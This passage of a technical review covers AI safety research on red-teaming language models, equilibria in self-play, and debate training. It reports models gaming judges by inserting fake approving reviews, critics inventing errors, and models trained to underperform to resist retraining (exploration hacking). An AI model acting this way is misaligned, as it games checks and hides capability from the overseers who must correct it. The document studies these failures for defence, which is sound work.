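A stronger attacker can also make the defender more cautious. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model against attackers of two sizes. After training against the smaller attacker, the defender answered 95.6% of disguised harmless requests, and 31.7% of disguised harmful ones succeeded. After training against an attacker twice as large, it answered 88.8% of the harmless requests, and 21.2% of the harmful ones succeeded. Both defenders answered about 94% or more of the plain harmless requests.

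Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their defenders refuse far fewer plain harmless requests than the self-play model, which answered only 82.8% of them. They took that figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 82.4% for the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 95.6% for the original model in their own tests. Self-play therefore did not increase refusals in Paulus and colleagues' tests, and most of the apparent difference comes from how each team tested its models.

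Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 are much less consistent. Liu and colleagues report that it answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests after their training. When Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code, the share fell from 98.8% to 72.8%, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. Paulus and colleagues' own defender answered 69.9% of the disguised requests, though it answered more of the plain ones than the original model did. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a version of Llama without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of the disguised requests. Whether the defender becomes evasive seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the details of training.

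None of these defenders is close to the theorem's ideal of safety on every prompt. When attackers could spread a request over several turns and try ten approaches, they succeeded on 94.9% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model and 79.1% against DACE. GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, did much better in a narrower test, where GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time on one set of prompt-injection tasks. On the strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

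### When the attacker stops exploring

The theorem relies on an attacker that finds any prompt on which the defender is weak. But trained attackers often settle on a few attacks that work and stop looking for others. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when the target model is fixed. The easiest attacks bring high rewards early, so the attacker has little reason to explore harder ones, even when its training explicitly encourages variety.

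Their remedy is to train the target periodically to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its starting weights. The old attacks no longer earn reward, so the attacker has to find new ones. Attackers trained this way succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the ordinary method's attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new method's attacks. The new method required 6% more computation.

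Self-play has a similar effect because the defender keeps learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. But in Wallace and colleagues' early self-play experiments with one defender, the attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

They got more varied attacks by training the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. An attack that beats all of them is hard to find, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its weakness. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

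An attacker can vary its wording and still use only a few strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests, and that two methods for keeping its word choice more random did not solve the problem. DACE, the method of Yu and colleagues, instead rewards the attacker for using neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. Late in training, its attacker used 88% of the 120 combinations, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, but it still used some far more often than others. Entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread, was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, where a perfectly even spread would give 4.79.

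Collapse can also look like success, because attacks fail more often whether the defender improves or the attacker gets worse. Wen and colleagues saw MAGIC's attacker beat its defender less and less often, and concluded that the game was approaching equilibrium. Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MAGIC, later tested its attacker on four models it had not trained against. An untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 training steps, but only 14.3% after 300.

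MAGIC's defender was also less secure than it appeared in the training game. The attacker from step 300 beat it 3.8% of the time, but the untrained attacker beat it 10.5% of the time. Trainers therefore need to test a defender against other attackers, and its attacker against other defenders, to find out whether the defender is improving. Yu and colleagues also save successful attacks and keep training the defender on them, because a defender can become vulnerable again to attacks it no longer encounters.

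### Does playing the attacker make a model less honest?

This question arises mainly when one model plays both attacker and defender. GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks written by a separate model, and MAGIC also uses separate models. Liu and colleagues use one policy for both roles. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) does too, with a judge that scores each reply from 1 to 5 and complementary rewards for the two roles.

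Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be an unsafe defender. A user might, for example, recreate the instructions that put it in the attacker's role. Wen and colleagues object that training for the two roles pushes the same weights in opposite directions. *Reflections and Fragments* compares the weight updates for each role and concludes that they conflict. It gives each role its own small set of additional weights, so that neither role's updates can undo the other's.

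Liu and colleagues' models became safer even though the attacker and defender shared weights. In their closest comparison, Paulus and colleagues separated the weights and changed the attacker's reward, but still scored replies one at a time. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of successful attacks fell from 41.1% with self-play to 22.3% on one test, but only from 16.8% to 14.9% on another. Their full method, which compares pairs of replies and uses a different training algorithm, reached 8.5% and 4.7%. Shared weights may therefore be part of the problem, but much of the improvement came from other changes.

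These arguments and results concern safety and efficient learning. None of the experiments tests whether a model that has practised deception as an attacker becomes more willing to deceive people in ordinary conversation.

The nearest measurement is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues list scores of 48.1 for the self-play model and 48.7 for Paulus and colleagues' defender. Only the self-play model shares its weights with an attacker, and the two scores are close, so they give no sign that sharing matters. The original model scored 51.5 and Bullwinkel and colleagues' own defenders about 51, but the two lower scores come from another team's tests. TruthfulQA also measures correctness, which differs from honesty because a model can give a wrong answer that it has worked out to be right.

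OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve several qualities, including honesty. This was sensible, but we can't tell from it whether GPT-Red would have become less honest without those tasks. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same defence tasks, have only one also play the attacker, and compare how often each lies when nobody has asked it to attack.

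## Does training reach the equilibrium that the theory describes?

In the red-teaming method MAGIC, the attacker was getting worse while training seemed to be approaching equilibrium. The theorems about honest equilibria raise a similar problem, because training only moves the two models towards whatever has recently earned reward, which may not lead to an equilibrium.

### What learning removes

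Learning removes strictly dominated strategies fairly reliably. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) studies players who keep a running score for every strategy, the total payoff it would have earned so far. Each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes expected score minus a penalty, which stops the player from settling on one strategy too early. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, the probability of each strategy is proportional to the exponential of its score.

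Suppose one strategy does better than another by at least δ whatever the opponent does. The difference between their scores then grows by at least δ per unit of time, so under the entropy penalty the ratio of the worse strategy's probability to the better one's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt). Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that the probability of a strictly dominated strategy goes to zero under every penalty in their class, even if the opponents learn by some other rule or don't learn at all.

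In the small game of truth and falsehood, telling the truth earns 0.6 more per game than lying when the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time. A player who starts out lying half the time will lie only about 0.25% of the time once the scores cover ten games. But if the judge sides with the truth only 30% of the time, honesty is the dominated strategy, and the same player will tell the truth only about 2% of the time after ten games.

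Weakly dominated strategies can survive. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove only that either the weakly dominated strategy dies out or all the opposing strategies that punish it do. A lie that is penalized only when an opponent checks it may therefore survive because the checking dies out first. This is a reason to have a trusted program make the random checks in Li and colleagues' protocol, where honesty is only weakly dominant for the prover.

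These results assume finitely many strategies, continuous time, and a score for every strategy, including those the player never tries. Random noise in the payoffs doesn't change the result for strictly dominated strategies, according to *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014). But the result depends on the learning rule. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) describes rules for copying other players that favour rare or common strategies. Under such rules, a dominated strategy can remain in frequent use even when it is clearly worse.

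### Going round in circles

If no strategy is dominated, play may never settle down. In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Let a be A's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let b be the same for B. A's average payoff is ab, and B's is −ab. In plain gradient play, each player repeatedly changes its own number in the direction that raises its payoff:

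a ← a + ηb and b ← b − ηa,

where η is the step size. If B favours heads, A moves towards heads. B then moves towards tails, A follows, and so on. Each step multiplies a² + b², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + η². Very small steps therefore trace something close to a circle, and larger ones spiral outward. Suppose η is 0.1, A starts by showing heads 60% of the time, and B starts at 50%. After about 330 steps, or just over five circuits, one player is showing the same side every time.

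The average over these steps still approaches equilibrium. Since each step changes a by ηb, the average of b over T steps is the total change in a divided by ηT. That change is at most 2, so after 300 steps the average of b is within 0.07 of zero.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that all score-based rules cycle in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use every strategy. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different penalties. These rules can converge in a zero-sum game only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. A game in which honesty is the only equilibrium strategy for both sides could meet this condition, but Kuhn's poker game cannot, because its second player has to randomise.

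### What the last checkpoint can hide

Developers usually deploy the final model from training, not an average of all the models along the way. Suppose training in matching pennies stops when A shows heads 80% of the time and B shows it 50% of the time. A's average payoff is zero, as in equilibrium. But a new opponent who has noticed A's habit can win an average of 0.6 points per game by always showing tails. Similarly, a debater's last checkpoint might rely on a trick that its training opponent has stopped checking for, and developers could not tell this from its reward.

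To deploy the average, a lab would save many checkpoints and draw one at random at the start of each conversation. (Averaging the networks' weights would generally not give the same behaviour.) The random draw protects a game player as long as its opponent can't tell which checkpoint it is facing. It is much less useful for honesty, because if a third of the checkpoints bluff, about a third of conversations will be with a model that bluffs.

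### Regret and regularization

Poker researchers dealt with cycling by using each player's average strategy. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per game by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If neither player's regret is above ε, A's best reply to B's average strategy earns at most ε more than A actually earned, and the same is true for B. Neither player can then gain more than 2ε by changing only its own average strategy, so the two average strategies are close to equilibrium.

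Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps regret low separately at each decision point, defined by everything the player knows at that moment. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why CFR is hard to combine with neural networks. The simplest version has to give extra weight to rare sequences of moves, which makes its estimates very noisy, especially in long games, and only its average strategy converges.

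Low regret is a weaker guarantee when the game isn't zero-sum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that, in some games, players can have no regret while playing only strictly dominated strategies. Low regret alone is therefore not enough to show that training has reached equilibrium in prover-verifier games or GPT-Red, whose rewards are not strictly zero-sum.

Regularization aims to make the last strategy converge, by charging players for moving away from a reference strategy. In matching pennies, the updates become

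a ← a + η(b − αa) and b ← b − η(a + αb),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1.5% per step, and after 300 steps it is about a hundredth of what it was. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps, because the path spirals outward again once η exceeds 2α/(1 + α²).

This works in matching pennies because the penalty pulls towards 50%, which is also the equilibrium. In Kuhn's game, the same penalty would generally shift the bluffing rate away from one third. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a method called R-NaD, which repeatedly replaces the reference with the strategy it has just reached.

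A fixed entropy penalty also prevents lying from dying out. In the small debate game with a penalty of strength α, training settles at a lie-to-truth ratio of e^(−L/α), where L is how much more honesty earns per game than lying. With α = 0.2, about 5% of statements are lies at L = 0.6, and 46% are at L = 0.03. The players in Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's theorem avoid this because their scores keep growing, so the penalty matters less and less. Language-model training usually penalises departures from the starting model instead, so when honesty has only a small advantage, the result depends heavily on how honest that model was.

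Rudolph and colleagues tested whether specialised algorithms are needed. They trained seven algorithms on five games of hidden information, such as Liar's Dice and a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each trained player. In 7,000 training runs, general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, did at least as well as R-NaD and methods derived from CFR and other game-solving algorithms.

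This is encouraging, but four of the five games are quite similar, and the study included only one method derived from CFR. The policy-gradient methods also used a stronger entropy penalty than is usual when training a single agent. Liar's Dice rewards bluffing at the right rate, so a player that is hard to beat at it is not honest. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy-gradient method has best-iterate convergence to an equilibrium of the game with penalties, which means that some checkpoint comes close to that equilibrium, though it may not be the last one.

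### When strategies are sentences

A debater chooses among far more strategies than a poker player. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies learning in games where the number of possible moves, N, is far too large to list. A 1,000-bit message, about 125 characters long, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

One bound on regret assumes that the learner can call an oracle, a program that finds the move that would have done best against the opponent's past play. A player that always made this move would be predictable, so the oracle first adds a random bonus to each move's score. Average regret after T rounds is then at most proportional to √(ln N / T), where N is the number of possible moves. Ignoring constant factors, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds for the 1,000-bit message. Without the random bonuses, no efficient algorithm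 can guarantee total regret below the order of √N, which is about 2⁵⁰⁰ here.

Chen and colleagues also added randomness to debates between GPT-3.5 models on 100 reading questions. The judge chose the right answer significantly more often when the debaters varied their wording at random and saw noisy versions of the judge's scores. But the models did not train on these debates, so the experiment provides little evidence about convergence.

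The oracle is a very strong assumption because it guarantees that the learner finds a winning honest argument if one exists, however unlikely the model was to write it. In real training, the model has to find such an argument by trial and error.

### Two claims in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

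1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because the debate training continues.
4. That many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first two claims are useful only together. A bound on mistakes at equilibrium does not apply to a model whose training stopped somewhere else, and reaching equilibrium does not help if the judge rewards false answers there.

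Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. First, there must be a pair of models that can play the equilibrium without too much computing power, which a proof could show. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium, where neither model can improve by a small change to its weights. Diminishing gains from further training would be evidence of this. Third, the local equilibrium must be approximately global, meaning that neither model could do much better with a very different policy. The evidence for the third part is the weakest. Algorithms can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debates are too large for that.

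How close training gets to the equilibrium also matters. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, being wrong on one question in ten lowered the average reward that the prover could count on by only about 0.0004. A prover within 0.0004 of the best possible reward could therefore still be wrong on a tenth of questions. If rewards vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of half a point, measuring the average with a standard error of 0.0004 takes more than 1.5 million debates. A reward curve that looks flat is therefore weak evidence that the agent is honest.

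### The winning argument that never gets tried

Honesty could lose in training even if it strictly dominates lying in the game, because reinforcement learning scores only what the model actually writes. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose a certain honest argument would always win, but the model writes it only once in 100,000 attempts. With 16 answers per group, it appears in about one group in 6,250, and the other groups don't directly reinforce it.

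The opponent can have the same problem. Training doesn't penalize a false argument if the opponent never tries the objection that would defeat it. Two copies of one model may both miss that objection, and their rewards may then stop changing even though a better reply exists.

This can happen without any intent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent is meant to go round a track and earns points for stepping on arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile and scored about 9 of roughly 50 available points. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning in these worlds, they settled on whatever worked early, before finding the intended behaviour. Prompts to explore and changes to the entropy penalty did not solve the problem. These were single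 agents with a deliberately flawed reward, so it is still unknown how often trained debaters get stuck in the same way.

A model might also avoid an argument to keep training from reinforcing it, which is called exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to restore their performance with reinforcement learning. On four-option biology questions, a model that had learned to pick wrong answers recovered from 25% to over 50% accuracy, but one that had learned to pick the shortest answer did not improve. Such a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees a question, so GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

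Jang and colleagues had trained these models to resist, and the models reasoned openly about underperforming. Another model could distinguish them from models that were simply less capable by reading their outputs. Frontier models without such training sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their own training, but were less likely to act on it.

A debater could do this and still win debates. It could avoid certain arguments, such as counterarguments it didn't want people to know about, and win with others, so its reward curve would look normal.

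### How a developer could look for missing arguments

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration, and they call this a major gap in their safety case. However, a developer would only need to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, whether by accident or on purpose, and wouldn't have to prove anything about its motives.

One of their suggestions is to freeze the first debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any easy way to beat her. A developer could also freeze Bob and keep training Alice, which would test more directly whether she had overlooked a winning argument. Either test can reveal a weakness, but failing to find one does not prove that no better strategy exists. Both tests are also less convincing if the model still in training is suspected of holding back.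 Matches against debaters from other training runs would be a further check.

Another suggestion is to have a trusted model write many arguments for each question and keep the best. If these often beat the trained debater's arguments, training has missed stronger arguments. With 1,000 attempts, this method has a 63% chance of finding an argument that the trusted model writes once in 1,000 attempts, but only a 1% chance of finding one that it writes once in 100,000.

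Buhl and colleagues also propose training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and looking inside the network for signs that training stopped too early. They suggest studying models deliberately trained to hold back. Jang and colleagues have since done this in a setting other than debate.

Developers can also train a model on examples of the missing behaviour. When Jang and colleagues trained one of their resistant models on examples of good work, it recovered within ten training steps. A developer could start debate training with examples of strong honest arguments. These are easiest to write for questions that people can already answer, but debate is meant for questions where nobody may be able to write the winning argument in advance.

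## What happens when language models are trained or tested as debaters?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can train debaters without using the answer, then check whether the models have become more accurate. They did this in few experiments before 2026. In most, they assigned each debater an answer to defend and measured how often the judge picked the correct one. This estimates p, the chance that the truth beats a lie, but a debater that must defend a false answer can't learn to give a true one.

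### Stories the judge cannot read

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories, as described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters had read the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and could show certified quotations from it to the judge, who had not read it. For comparison, a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate worked in this setting when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

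Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
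| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, so the judge became more accurate. When a single consultant argued without an opponent, being more persuasive made the judge less accurate.

About 65% of the human judgments carried at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. For the overall accuracy to be 88%, about 77% of the rest must have been right, so the judges usually chose the correct answer even when they were unsure. But a debater free to choose its answer could still lie only on questions the judge handles poorly, as in the game with two types of question, and an average would not show this.

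These debates also favored the honest debater. A program checked every quotation, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check a debater could have invented a different story to fit its answer. Their models had been trained to be honest, too, so they may have been bad at lying.

Much of debate's benefit may depend on hiding the text from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In 2024, Kenton and several colleagues who later worked on the training study tested debates on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate helped much less on these tasks than on stories. A debater that has read a story the judge hasn't can settle a question by quoting the right sentence, but if its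 only advantage is better reasoning, it has to get the judge to follow that reasoning.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the model quoted almost twice as many words in its speeches. Training a consultant produced no such gain, and the consultant became more repetitive.

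Rebuttals did little to improve judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers, although debate is supposed to work by having one side expose the other's errors.

### Training against a weaker judge

In a training study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used no hidden text. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

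The model solved the problem as the writer and replied with a single critique as the critic. It could reason privately first in both roles. The judge then decided whether the writer's final answer was right. The critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding the limit.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without a critic, once with rewards from the judge and once with rewards from the answer key. The table gives accuracy on problems not used in training.

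| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, or only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up afterwards. On tasks with no answer key, trainers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that is safe to keep running.

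The judge's errors were tracked with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't improve when a judge simply accepts most answers at random. The judge's coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

These results come from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the writer. Slower training would delay reward hacking as well as learning, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critic. A run without a critic at the lower rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

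### Writing the judge's verdict for it

When trained without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

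In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed? The model assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, so it counted only the possible sets of remaining letters among the first seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the possible sets gives 704. The judge accepted the model's solution, which included an imaginary review in which the critic "can't find flaws".

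A trick like this works on almost any problem, but the model has to work out each correct solution separately. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward gains from training with a judge carried over to new problems better than those from training with the answer key. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics correctly.

They also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the model hacked the judge even faster. When the model had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

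### A critic with no reason to concede

Debate removed the impersonation, though the writer still took shortcuts and occasionally said a problem was flawed. The critic often pointed out the writer's errors. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the writer gave a minimum value that no allowed numbers could produce. The critic noted this, and the judge ruled against the writer.

The critic's reward is the share of votes against the writer, whether or not the writer is right. If a solution is correct, admitting it earns the critic almost nothing, while a false objection earns whatever votes it wins. As long as false objections carry no penalty, honest concession never earns more than objecting and sometimes earns less. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, as expected from these incentives. It quibbled instead over details such as whether a problem meant real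 or complex numbers. It learned the same behaviour even when instructed that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a motivated defence lawyer and plan to deploy only the writer's first answer. They were less happy with the critic's use of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule in its favour. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, it won almost every debate and the writer's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

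A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily make the writer dishonest. The writer's incentive depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, which can differ considerably from the judge's accuracy. In the invented example below, three quarters of the writer's answers are right.

| Who has learned to fool the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Extra reward for a right answer |
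|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 98% | 95% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Critic | 30% | 10% | 45% | 0.20 |

The second judge is wrong more than half the time but gives the writer a much stronger incentive to be right. Kenton and colleagues describe similar results from a concurrent experiment, in which another team trained a smaller model on easier mathematics. The writer became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. This can't continue indefinitely, because once the critic wins every debate, the writer earns the same reward for right and wrong answers.

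### When does debate training stop helping?

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see whether the players were still improving, the researchers matched each writer against critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run, up to 5% of training away. The writer improved against a fixed critic until about the 40% mark, and the critic improved against a fixed writer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

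This suggests that training had settled, but perhaps only at a local equilibrium, because a very different opponent might still have beaten the final models.

The critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than it could persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. If so, training the debaters more would not have helped much.

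Extending the debate by letting the writer answer the critique helped a weak judge but not the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The writer's rebuttal then brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with no rebuttal. But the critic bluffed constantly against the weak judge, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the writer had misread the problem.

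Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could correct dishonesty. When they told the writer to give convincing wrong answers, training still raised its accuracy to about the normal peak. But a critic told to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training. Right answers were easier to defend, so the reward favored them in the writer's case, but it did not discourage the critic from inventing errors. This was a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

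### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the writer, because early experiments with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. But Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a fixed critic provided almost all the benefit.

Arcadia Alignment simulated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no significant difference to accuracy.

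These results may be compatible. Selecting from 50 solutions can't produce a trick that a model would develop only over many training steps, so a fixed critic may be enough for the milder hacks that selection finds. The models also wrote their solutions and critiques without private reasoning, and Arcadia Alignment say that their method is too noisy to detect small benefits from a better critic. They also found that, on formal proofs, a rebuttal lowered accuracy and giving the writer more time to think worked better than debate.

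Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a judge, without training either one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic could agree with the answer. They scored judges giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the writer for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

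The debating model could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before training.

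Guan and Hou's training experiment with prover-estimator debate failed at an earlier stage. They had models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long stories. The prover barely changed during training and often split claims into unrelated pieces, while the estimator often gave probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou argue that the protocol's incentives are hard to turn into something models can learn. But the models were so small and the debates so short that the failure is weak evidence about whether a capable prover would learn to be honest.

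### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

A debater that defends a wrong answer may believe it, so Carro and colleagues measured what four models believed before having them debate. They asked each model 300 moral and other subjective questions, five times each, and took its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145.

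All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. When the models took turns speaking, this advantage was fairly small for GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and much larger for GPT-4o. Carro and colleagues take the advantage as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions may also explain this. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it. Many of the questions were also easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If the debaters and the judge mostly agreed on such questions, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for what the judge already believed.

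When Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare arguments without saying who had won, it generally rated the arguments a model made against its own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. This is a reason not to treat the quality of an argument as a sign of sincerity.

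The models' choice of side is more direct evidence about incentives. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's beliefs, then let the model choose which side to argue. Models frequently switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without the description. They adapted to the judge without being trained to, and training rewards this whenever they guess correctly which side the judge favours.

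Human judges may not give the truth much of an advantage either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed factual claims with language models. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when a model was doing the persuading than when a person was, which may mean the advantage shrinks as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in their debates, but their judges heard both sides and could trust the quotations.

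## Which changes to the rules make truth the better reply?

When the truth has little advantage with a judge, a designer can change the rewards for lying and honesty. Some rules that do this are specific to one kind of game, such as cross-examination in debate, the verifier's early commitment in prover-verifier games, or Li and colleagues' limit on how sensitive an argument may be. Changes to the score alone, such as a penalty for lies that an audit exposes, can be used in almost any of the games.

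### How often to audit

In the small game of truth and falsehood, the judge sides with a truthful debater over a liar with probability p. Suppose that experts also investigate some of the answers and expose any given lie with probability d. A debater they catch lying loses the debate. Against an honest opponent, a liar now wins only if it escapes the experts and fools the judge, which happens with probability (1 − d)(1 − p). An honest debater would win half of these games, so lying stops paying when

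(1 − d)(1 − p) < 1/2, or d > (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p).

If the judge sees through a lie with probability p = 0.3, a liar beats an honest opponent 70% of the time without audits. For truth to be the better reply, the probability d that an expert audit exposes the lie has to exceed 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. This threshold rises as the judge gets worse, to 0.44 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 for a judge that always believes the liar. It never exceeds 0.5, because a debater that loses at least half of its games to audits can't win more than half overall.

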